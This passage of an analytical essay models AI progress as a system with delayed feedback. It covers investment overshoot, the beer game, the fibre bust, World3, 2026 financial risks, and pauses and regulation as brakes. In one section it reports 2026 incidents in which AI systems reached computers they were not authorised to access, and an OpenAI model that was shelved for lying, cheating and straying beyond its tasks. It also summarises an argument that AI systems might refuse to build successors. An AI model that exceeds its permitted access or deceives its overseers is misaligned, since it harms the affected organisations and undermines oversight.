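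A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed this in 1954, using election polls as his example. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if no poll appeared, and that each percentage point above 50 in a published poll attracts another 0.2% of voters. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%, but if the pollster publishes 52.5%, the candidate gets exactly that. Simon proved that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the published forecast.

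More than one forecast may be self-fulfilling, however. Suppose investors pay for a doubling of computing power if they expect it to double, and otherwise pay for no new computing power. A forecast of doubling and a forecast of no growth would then both come true, so a correct forecast of computing power would be weak evidence that the forecaster understood the technology. Forecasts of capability are less likely to fulfil themselves than forecasts of spending, because investors' belief can get a data centre built without improving the models trained in it.

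## How late corrections produce overshoot

Companies order data centres years before they know how much customers will pay to use them. If demand then falls short, builders still finish the data centres they have started, so capacity keeps growing.

### What can overshoot

Spending overshoots when companies invest more than their later revenue can repay, but it can fall quickly because managers can stop signing contracts. Capacity overshoots when companies own more chips than they can use profitably. It shrinks slowly because a chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its running costs. Expectations overshoot when investors pay for profits that never come, and they can reverse within hours. On 13 October 2026, during a sell-off of AI shares across Asia, South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 7% before closing 5.5% lower, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its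 Forecast for World Growth This Year*.

The rate of progress can overshoot too. Leading AI companies cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, so progress may slow even if nothing has gone wrong.

Capability rarely falls, because researchers don't forget published methods and anyone with a copy of a trained model can keep running it. An overshoot in capability is therefore normally followed by slower progress. However, a laboratory's unpublished methods might be lost if it goes bankrupt, or a company might withdraw a model that costs too much to run, so the best model on sale could get worse for a while. Capability can also advance faster than the safeguards around it, which has more to do with accidents and regulation than with money.

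### A growth curve with a delay

The simplest equation for growth towards a limit is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in 1838. A population grows exponentially at first, slows as it fills its habitat, and levels off without ever exceeding the limit. Real populations sometimes do exceed it. As Baker and Röst (2019), in *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology*, recount, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay in 1948 to explain the ups and downs of water fleas, whose fertility depends partly on how crowded they were in the past:

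dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t−τ)/K)

For AI, N could be the amount of installed computing power and K the amount that customers can pay for. The growth rate when N is far below K is r, which is unrelated to the returns to research. The delay is τ, so growth today depends on how close N was to K a time τ ago.

The behaviour near the limit depends only on the product rτ:

- Up to 1/e, or about 0.37, N approaches the limit without passing it.
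- Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, N overshoots and swings around the limit, but the swings get smaller and N settles.
- Above π/2, the swings never die out.

Both thresholds follow from the behavior of small deviations. If N is K(1 + x) and x is small, the equation becomes dx/dt = −r x(t−τ). In a smooth approach, x shrinks exponentially at some rate u, which requires u e^(−uτ) = r. The left side is at most 1/(eτ), so no such rate exists when rτ is above 1/e. At the other threshold, the correction arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, so a full cycle lasts four times the delay. The correction is strongest as x passes through zero, where it pushes N past K again, and the swings keep their size.

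This argument covers only small deviations. In 1955 the mathematician Edward Wright conjectured that large ones also die out for every rτ up to π/2, and *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) showed that he was right.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which gives an r of ln 3.3, or about 1.19. At that rate, delays longer than about 4 months cause overshoot, and delays longer than about 16 months cause lasting cycles. The table gives approximate results for a stock that starts at 3% of its limit.

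| Delay | rτ | First peak | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.30 | no overshoot | N levels off at the limit |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 3% above the limit | N settles almost immediately |
| 12 months | 1.19 | 47% above | N falls to 28% below, rises to 18% above, and gradually settles |
| 18 months | 1.79 | 2.4 times the limit | N falls to about a sixth of the limit, and the cycles continue |

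With a one-year delay, N's growth when it reaches the limit depends on its level a year earlier, which was about 41% of the limit. N is therefore still growing fast enough to double in a year.

Slower growth reduces the overshoot as much as a shorter delay does. With a one-year delay but growth of only 1.8-fold a year, the overshoot would again be about 3%.

Buying chips takes about half a year and building a new data centre takes one to two years, and managers also need time to notice a surplus. With delays this long, the equation predicts large or even endless swings for anything that requires a new building, but it is unrealistic in two ways. In the 18-month case, N falls by more than 90% in under three years, while companies would be unlikely to scrap working chips that quickly. In practice, the violent swings would be in purchases. The equation also keeps the limit fixed, whereas demand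 for AI has been growing fast. If demand doubled every year, it would absorb a 47% surplus in about seven months.

Baker and Röst report that biological modellers criticised Hutchinson's equation because it has no separate terms for births and deaths and because he inserted the delay without deriving it from a mechanism. The ecologist Robert May fitted the equation to a population of blowflies, but its parameters didn't correspond to anything measurable about the flies. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) adds that Hutchinson did not model the food supply explicitly. Equations derived from a mechanism often behave differently. In Baker and Röst's model, cells stop moving for a fixed time before they divide, and the population always settles, though sometimes only after a long series of swings. The thresholds of 4 and 16 months therefore help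 show how growth and delay interact, but they are not predictions.

The equation also leaves out planning. A company can slow down before its chips arrive if its managers take into account how many are on order.

### The beer game

Experiments suggest that people often don't allow for delays when they make corrections. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known 1989 journal article, analysed a board game that MIT uses to teach management. Four players run a supply chain for beer as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below and order more from the supplier above. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out.

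Each player starts with 12 cases. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar. Consumers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees this change, and the players may not discuss it. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest costs.

This one change caused large swings in every team's supply chain. The factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what consumers were buying. Players first ran out of beer, and their backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and their stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30.

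The teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark, which was the lowest cost possible using a simple ordering rule and the same limited information. Sterman used this benchmark because the true optimum was too complicated to calculate.

To find out what went wrong, he fitted a similar rule to each player's decisions. In this rule, players order what they expect to sell, plus a fraction of the gap between the beer they want and the beer they have. The size of that gap depends on how much of the beer already on order they count as theirs. Someone who is 30 cases short and counts none of the beer on order might order 30 cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery, and end up with 90. On average, players counted only 34% of the beer on order, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds.

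One factory manager ordered about two thirds of the shortfall each week and ignored the beer already on the way. Those orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager received orders from the distributor that varied even more, but counted all the beer in production and made up only about a third of the shortfall each week. That factory's orders varied less than the distributor's.

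Afterwards, most players blamed the consumers. When Sterman asked them to sketch consumer demand, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and many were shocked to see the real pattern. They thought better forecasts would have helped. Sterman argues that even a perfect forecast of demand would not stop people from ordering too much if they ignore what they have already ordered.

Sterman collected 48 games but kept only 11, because the players' records in the others contained too many errors. The discarded games tended to be more extreme, so the results probably look slightly better than they were. A more serious concern is that a board game may not represent real companies, which have planning departments and more than a few minutes for each decision. Sterman finds it implausible that managers forget their own orders. He thinks the problem in real markets is that the orders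 are spread among competitors who don't know one another's plans. If five AI companies each expect to win 40% of a market and build for it, together they build twice what the market needs, even though each has counted its own orders correctly.

### The fibre boom

Telecommunications companies made a mistake of this kind at the end of the 1990s. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It attributes both to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and the forecasts were highly inaccurate.

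In the most famous example, executives and government officials repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, while Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Many companies laid long-distance cables to carry the same expected traffic. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which greatly increased the capacity of cables already in the ground.

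Companies were using less than 3% of the fibre they had laid in the United States, according to an often-quoted estimate from 2001. This overstates the surplus, because it makes sense to lay spare strands when digging a trench costs much more than the fibre. The financial damage is clearer. American network operators cut capital spending from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom. WorldCom, one of the largest operators, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $107 billion in assets, after hiding its losses through accounting fraud.

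Internet traffic kept growing rapidly while investment halved, and the surplus fibre made bandwidth cheap for later companies. AI investment could similarly crash without AI disappointing its users, if demand grew more slowly than companies had planned for. The surplus would be less useful, though, because AI chips become outdated within years, while fibre lasts for decades.

### The Limits to Growth

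The best-known forecast of overshoot is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders, and built on earlier work by Forrester, who founded system dynamics. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

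Population and capital grow through reinforcing loops. More people have more children, and factories make the machines for more factories. The effects that limit this growth come late. Pollution, for example, harms health and harvests only years after its release.

In the model's standard run, industry first uses up the resources that are easiest to extract. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out machines. Industrial output then collapses, and food production and population decline. If the world starts with twice the resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse instead. The decline is worse than a swing in Hutchinson's equation because overshoot lowers the limit itself, as when overused soil loses its fertility. In other runs, the world avoids collapse by limiting births and investment early enough. The book presents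 these runs as possible patterns of behaviour, not as predictions for specific dates.

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked this way of modelling in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". His direct target was *World Dynamics*, Forrester's 1971 book about a simpler predecessor of World3. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against data. For example, the model assumed that birth rates rise with living standards, although birth rates in rich countries had fallen. It also left out technological progress and the way high prices encourage people to replace scarce materials. When Nordhaus changed these assumptions, the results changed dramatically.

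Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested the link between living standards and births as if nothing else had changed, while in the historical data food, crowding and pollution had changed too. This is a fair answer about births, but it doesn't address the model's sensitivity to technology. Researchers at the University of Sussex found the same weakness in World3. In their runs, collapse disappeared if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control improved by one or two per cent a year. The defenders' best response is that such improvements cost money and take time, so nobody can assume they will continue indefinitely or arrive when needed.

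Later comparisons with data look more favourable. In 2008 Graham Turner found that the years from 1970 to 2000 had followed the standard run quite closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with more recent data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

However, the scenarios barely differ before about 2020. A good match with the data up to then mainly shows that the model got the growth phase right, and a simple trend line might have done as well. Overshoot in AI is hard to forecast for the same reasons. Better algorithms or new customers could move the limit, and data from the growth phase give little evidence of where it is.

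### Signs of overbuilding in 2026

Financial authorities have become more worried about AI investment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says this investment has supported global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Investors have repeatedly changed their minds about what AI companies will earn. Major share indices fell by around 4–6% in three months, but valuations still looked "stretched" on some measures, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

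Much of the money is borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double to over $305 billion in 2026. That is about two fifths of the $777 billion in capital spending that Vanguard reports for them. Debt makes a late correction harder on a company, because it has to repay the debt whether or not customers come. Hyperscalers also have large commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts their total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion.

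In "circular" deals, companies in the same supply chain finance one another. Nvidia, for example, finances other companies in the AI supply chain. If a supplier helps its customers pay, its rising sales are weaker evidence that anyone further down the chain wants the product. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent money to their customers during the fibre boom.

The strongest evidence that companies aren't overbuilding is that computing power is still scarce. Anthropic has had to pay extra for capacity at short notice, and in estimates that Epoch AI cites, demand is growing much faster than supply. Fibre companies never had such a shortage, since most of their cables were idle.

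A shortage today does not rule out a surplus later. In the beer game, the worst shortages came about five weeks before the largest surpluses, because players reacted to empty shelves by ordering too much. Customers who fear they won't get enough chips may also order more than they need. Whether a surplus follows depends on how much capacity companies have on order compared with the revenue they will have when it arrives.

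Anthropic has commitments of nearly $900 billion. Spread evenly over 19 years, they would come to about $47 billion a year, less than the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But if most of the payments fall due in the next few years, the company needs much more growth.

The industry as a whole depends on growth even more. If hyperscalers' 2026 purchases last five years, they will cost about $155 billion a year, before electricity and interest. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was running at roughly $110 billion a year in the second half of 2026. The comparison is crude because hyperscalers have other customers and use AI in their own products. But it covers only one year's purchases, and analysts expect larger ones in 2027. The spending pays off if AI revenue keeps multiplying for another year or two, but it could become a serious burden if revenue levels off.

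In October 2026, the central forecast of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. If investors instead became disappointed and AI investment fell sharply, world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this was unlikely to cause a global recession. 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that if AI paid off sooner and more than expected, world output would be 0.6% higher by 2029, a gain a little over half the size of the potential loss.

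The conditions for overshoot are present: fast growth, long building times, and competitors who order without knowing one another's plans. None of this shows that companies have already built too much.

### What a spending cut would do to AI progress

The IMF's scenarios concern economic output, so we have to work out the effect on AI progress from the delays. Suppose that chips never wear out and that the industry has 275 installed and 438 on order, all due within a year. At the start of that year, investors lose confidence and companies halve their chip orders for the following years.

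| Year after the cut | Chips delivered | Chips installed at the end of the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 | 713 | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | 219 | 932 | 1.31-fold |
| 3 | 219 | 1,151 | 1.23-fold |

The first year looks like a boom because the chips delivered were ordered before the cut. Compute growth collapses only in the second year. If a time horizon doubles every 7 months while compute grows 3.3-fold a year, then in the model of Whitfill and colleagues it would eventually take about 31 months to double at the second year's rate of compute growth. Training and releasing new models adds several months before anyone can measure the slowdown. On these assumptions, benchmarks might show little effect until about a year and a half after the cut.

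A shortage of cash could have an earlier effect. AI companies that depend on investors might be unable to pay for chips that already exist, so they would cancel experiments or train smaller models. A single cut that halved the size of the next training run would set it back by only about five months of growth, because the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the budget also stopped growing, compute would fall further behind that trend every year.

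Other effects would partly offset this. Surplus chips are cheap to rent, so a laboratory with money could run more experiments on the same budget. If a company lost customers rather than investors, it could use the chips that had served those customers for research. Creditors of a bankrupt company would probably sell its chips to someone who would use them. Companies could also put more effort into algorithms, though it is unclear how far they would get without more experiments.

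The investment loop also works in reverse, which is the greater danger to progress. Slower growth in computing power means smaller improvements in models, which disappoint customers and investors and lead to further cuts. The limit is fixed in Hutchinson's equation, but here it would then fall, because investors who have just lost money may refuse to finance even capacity that would pay for itself. The slowdown could last well after the surplus chips are put to use.

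Orders and lending terms would change long before benchmark scores did. Business Standard reports that by November 2026, some private credit funds had become more selective about which data centres they would finance because they were concerned about repayment.

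## Accidents, public resistance and regulation as delayed brakes

People can also slow AI progress on purpose. As AI systems become more capable, they do more harm or cause more alarm, until companies, residents or lawmakers decide to slow development. This stabilising loop has several delays, because people take time to notice the harm, those with authority take time to decide how to respond, and their decision takes time to affect research.

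### How quickly companies noticed and reacted

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly gained access to computers they were not supposed to reach. The table shows how long it took outsiders to learn what had happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives most of the disclosure dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
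| Anthropic's Claude and three organisations | from April | 30 July | up to 4 months |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | 18 September | about 4 months |
| An Australian Medicare portal | June | September, through a report to the Australian government | about 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 21 July, when OpenAI announced its systems' role | just over a week |
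| An OpenAI research model's access to the internet | 20 September | by 25 September | 5 days at most |

The Hugging Face case came to light quickly partly because the victim itself noticed the intrusion. Google disclosed its case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, and Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,000 test runs. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many incidents may therefore have happened well before they were disclosed.

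OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew of a problem. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) says the company restricted its most capable models' use of code and internet tools in research immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The company also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training on tasks with scored results) for models it planned to release. It was responding partly to a possible danger rather than to harm already done. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

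The September pause began on the day of the incident and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. Until then, an outside forecaster could not have known whether training was still paused.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but it did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. Customers therefore got an improved Astra roughly two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

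The latest brake is a training delay at Anthropic. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

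Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long this delay is because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, only the company's own documents give the original start date. The article still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company's stock market prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

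### Laws and data centres

Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, at least six and a half years after the proposal. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows more than 2,000-fold in that time. These duties also restrict how companies use AI more than how they research it, so they would be a weak brake on the research loop even if they came sooner.

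New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. From 1 January 2027, the act will require developers of the most capable models to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This could shorten the time from detection to decision, but the 72 hours start only once the developer knows about the incident.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that normal policymaking would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. It also finds that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

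Residents who oppose data centres act on the investment loop instead. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, they had blocked $18 billion of American projects by early 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. In the following three months they blocked or delayed a further $98 billion. These sums are large even compared with the $416 billion that hyperscalers invested in 2025, although developers would have spent the money over several years.

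A blocked project has no immediate effect on AI research, because its chips would not have been running for another year or two. The company may also build somewhere else. A pause on grid approvals, like the one in Texas, is harder to avoid because it delays every project in the area that needs a connection, but it doesn't affect data centres that are already connected.

### A model of pausing AI

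A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a collaborative research programme, built a system dynamics model of how such brakes might work. The model has three layers: AI development and the market, present and expected future harms, and the political response, which feeds back into development.

AI capability grows through a reinforcing loop of better tools and more investment. Greater capability also helps safety research, though capability and safety work compete for resources. Harm and fear of losing control build up public grievance, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up the move from grievance to regulation, and industry lobbying obstructs it. Lobbying is also part of a reinforcing loop, since richer AI companies can spend more on preventing a pause.

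The team's main finding is that alarm weakens at every step between an incident and a law. If only half of it survives each of four steps, about 6% remains. For alarm to lead to a law, something therefore has to amplify it, such as an angry public or a politician who acts before voters demand it. The team also suggests that transparency laws, which seem weak, could matter a great deal if they help the government respond sooner.

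A smaller version of the model shows how strong the response has to be. The team describes its behaviour in words, and two equations reproduce it:

dC/dt = a(C − B)

dB/dt = c(C − B)

C is capability and B is the strength of the brakes. The gap between them makes both grow, and a and c determine how fast. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − c. Suppose capability starts at 100, the brakes start at 0, and a is 0.5 per year:

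- If c is 0.4, the gap grows by about 10% a year, and capability grows exponentially despite the brakes.
- If c is 0.5, the gap stays at 100, and capability rises by 50 every year.
- If c is 0.75, the gap closes, and capability levels off at 300.

These equations assume that the brakes respond to the gap immediately. If they instead respond to the gap from a year earlier, capability overshoots to about 335 in the last case. If the delay is longer than 1/a, which is two years here, no value of c makes capability settle.

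The full model is not a forecasting tool. It measures everything on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full AGI, and it treats accidents as a smooth flow, although real ones come as sudden shocks. The team has not yet tested how much the results change when the inputs do. The team also revised the model whenever the outcome looked implausible. Such revisions are a reasonable way to find gaps in an argument, but they mean that a plausible result is no evidence that the model is right.

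### Might AI systems hold back by themselves?

The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, proposes a brake that needs no human decision. He argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI system for the same reasons that it would threaten people. This is a reply to the usual argument that a goal-directed system would improve itself because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

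Salib's example is a system built to make as many paper clips as possible. It creates a more capable system with a copy of its own goal, but each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. The two then compete for steel, and the newer one is likely to win. When Salib writes about AI systems' reasons and fears, he means only that the systems would act as if they had them.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib thinks human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger but not to remove it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, if AI systems get to decide.

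Salib himself raises the objection that an arms race could force improvement even if every system would rather wait, because a system that holds back risks being overtaken by one that doesn't. He answers that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do, and cites research in algorithmic game theory. But companies would still be racing one another, and they could retrain or replace a system that refused to help. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, although nobody has solved how to give them the right goals. This doesn't refute Salib, because these systems can't yet build a successor alone, but the brake he describes has not slowed AI progress so far.

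### Postponing progress or changing its course

A single pause mostly delays progress without changing its growth rate. If research resumes at its old pace after two weeks, later models come two weeks late. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* gives the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 as just over a year, so two weeks is about 4% of a model generation. The two OpenAI pauses together are about 7%. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* stresses that other research and training continued in August, so the actual loss may be smaller.

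The safeguards that remain after a pause could slow progress more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. If this applied to all of a laboratory's work, the same chips would do about 17% less of it. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, that would be equivalent to a one-time loss of almost two months of growth.

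A brake that recurs with every model generation lengthens each cycle of the research loop, unlike a one-off brake. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

To illustrate the effect, the table applies Burtsev's limit on how fast a laboratory's lead can grow. It shows the lead's shortest possible doubling time, assuming that his ratio R is 1.5 and that the waiting period adds its full length to the delay before a gain speeds up research.

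| Delay without a waiting period | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 11.0 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 months | 5.1 months | 5.9 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 2.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

With a six-month delay, a 14-day wait hardly matters. If AI shortened the delay to one month, the same wait would make doubling take almost 1.5 times as long, and a 90-day wait would make it take four times as long. A waiting period is therefore most useful against very fast cycles, which worry people most. In practice it would slow progress less than the table suggests, because laboratories could run safety tests during the wait and continue their research with older models.

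Competition weakens all these brakes. A company that pauses alone can delay the best available AI by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If the rival is two months behind and the leader pauses for six months, the rival catches up after two months and then moves ahead, so the best model is only two months late. The delay would be longer if the rival depended on the leader's ideas.

Companies have good reason to worry about losing ground to competitors. In its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". UNN attributes Anthropic's choice of a 14-day period, rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, to pressure from rivals and investors.

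A national law would bind all of a country's companies, but the same problem would then arise between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one.

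Despite competition, OpenAI paused twice in one summer and Anthropic postponed a training run. Rivals may also slow down at the same time if they have similar accidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents within about two months. But these pauses lasted only weeks, so we can't infer from them whether a company would slow down for long enough to lose its lead.

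## Why causes with delayed effects are hard to identify

Builders can say how long a data centre takes to build, but forecasters also need to know how long extra computing power takes to produce better models. They cannot work out this delay by comparing past growth in computing power with past growth in capability, because both have grown too steadily.

### Steady growth hides the delay

Let T be training compute, whose natural logarithm rises by g every year, and let S be a capability score. Suppose S rises by b points whenever ln T rises by 1 (which means T grows about 2.7-fold), but only after a delay τ:

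S(t) = a + b ln T(t − τ)

With steady growth, this is the same as

S(t) = [a + b ln T(0) − bgτ] + bgt

The delay appears only inside the brackets, where it lowers the whole line by bgτ without changing the slope, bg. Since nobody knows a from other evidence, a long delay with a high a fits the data exactly as well as no delay with a low a.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that each additional log unit of compute is associated with about 6.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 4.5-fold growth, g is ln 4.5, or about 1.5, so the index should rise about 9.8 points a year whether the delay is zero or one year.

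We can tell the two cases apart only if the growth rate of compute changes. In the table, compute grows 4.5-fold a year until year 3 and 1.5-fold a year after that.

| Year | Training compute | Score with no delay | Score with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 119.6 | 119.6 |
| 3 | 91 | 129.3 | 129.3 |
| 4 | 137 | 132.0 | 139.1 |
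| 5 | 205 | 134.6 | 141.7 |

The gap reaches 7.1 points after a year and then stays there. If scores normally vary by 3 points around their trend, the gap takes about five months to exceed that variation. A forecaster would also have to know that compute had slowed, but Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024.

Steady growth also makes it hard to tell which input caused the gains. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while compute grew four- to fivefold. The same gain of 9.8 points a year would fit a theory in which compute has no effect and each log unit of staff adds about 10.7 points.

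### Sixty-seven years of data worth about three

Economists have the same difficulty with research in general. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted Jones's research equation to several fields. If effort and technology both grow exponentially, the data determine the ratio of λ (the effect of extra effort) to β (the rising difficulty of ideas), but not either value separately.

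The date of a blow-up depends on both λ and the ratio, so we could not calculate it from perfectly exponential data, no matter how many years the data covered.

Real data are never perfectly exponential, but they can come close. Erdil and colleagues used 67 years of US data on productivity and research effort, from 1948 to 2014. On a logarithmic scale, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the number of useful observations by 1 − ρ², which leaves about three of the 67.

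The estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. At the usual significance level, this could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. That doesn't show research is useless, because effort was measured as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated men, which may be a poor guide to the research that matters. The estimate of the ratio was much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only on the assumption that λ is positive.

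The chess program Stockfish provides better data because the effort behind it has been uneven. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, and the number of tests per day has risen and fallen since 2013. Erdil and colleagues could therefore estimate the exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, a ratio of about 0.8.

A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The shortcut is reliable when both series have settled into exponential growth, but Stockfish's had not. A more careful estimate gives a ratio of 0.8. If AI did all the research on Stockfish, progress would accelerate with a ratio of 2.4 and fade out with a ratio of 0.8. The more careful estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true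 ratio could be 1.

### Capability attracts the investment that is supposed to cause it

The derivation does not require τ to be positive. If compute followed capability by a year, rather than preceding it, steady growth would produce the same two lines. A chart of rising compute and rising scores is therefore consistent with compute improving models, but also with better models attracting money for compute that then does little to improve them.

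Researchers know that compute improves models because they can train the same kind of model at several sizes and see the larger ones do better. But because of the investment loop, some of the historical correlation between compute and progress exists because progress leads to more compute. Companies that have a good idea raise more money and buy more chips, and analysts then attribute the idea's effect to the chips.

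Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for Stockfish but did not correct for it. Tests will seem more useful than they are if people run more of them when the program is improving quickly, and less useful than they are if people run more when progress has stalled.

The standard correction is to find an instrument, something that changes the input but affects progress in no other way. An example would be a storm that cut power to half the computers running Stockfish's tests. Erdil and colleagues looked for a usable instrument but didn't find one.

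For AI, a pause on grid connections comes fairly close to a natural experiment, because it takes chips away from a company for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. But officials impose such pauses partly because data centres are growing so fast. A company that loses one site may also move its most valuable work to another, which would leave its models almost unaffected.

### Algorithmic progress is what compute leaves unexplained

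Researchers can count chips but can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much capability should have risen from compute alone and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't account for.

Suppose models improve in a year as if compute had grown 13.5-fold, while compute appears to have grown 4.5-fold. The remaining factor of 3 is credited to algorithms. If the company secretly increased its compute sixfold, the correct factor would be 2.25. Better training data and tuning for benchmarks also count as algorithmic progress unless someone measures them separately. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of algorithmic progress across all stages of training, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year.

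Results can depend heavily on the underlying statistics, even when governments collect them. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where one study using official economic growth figures found that productivity rose 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Another data set has a higher estimate of China's output in 1978, and puts productivity growth close to zero.

The method also assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Until recently hardly anyone had tested this for language models.

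### The transformer's growing advantage

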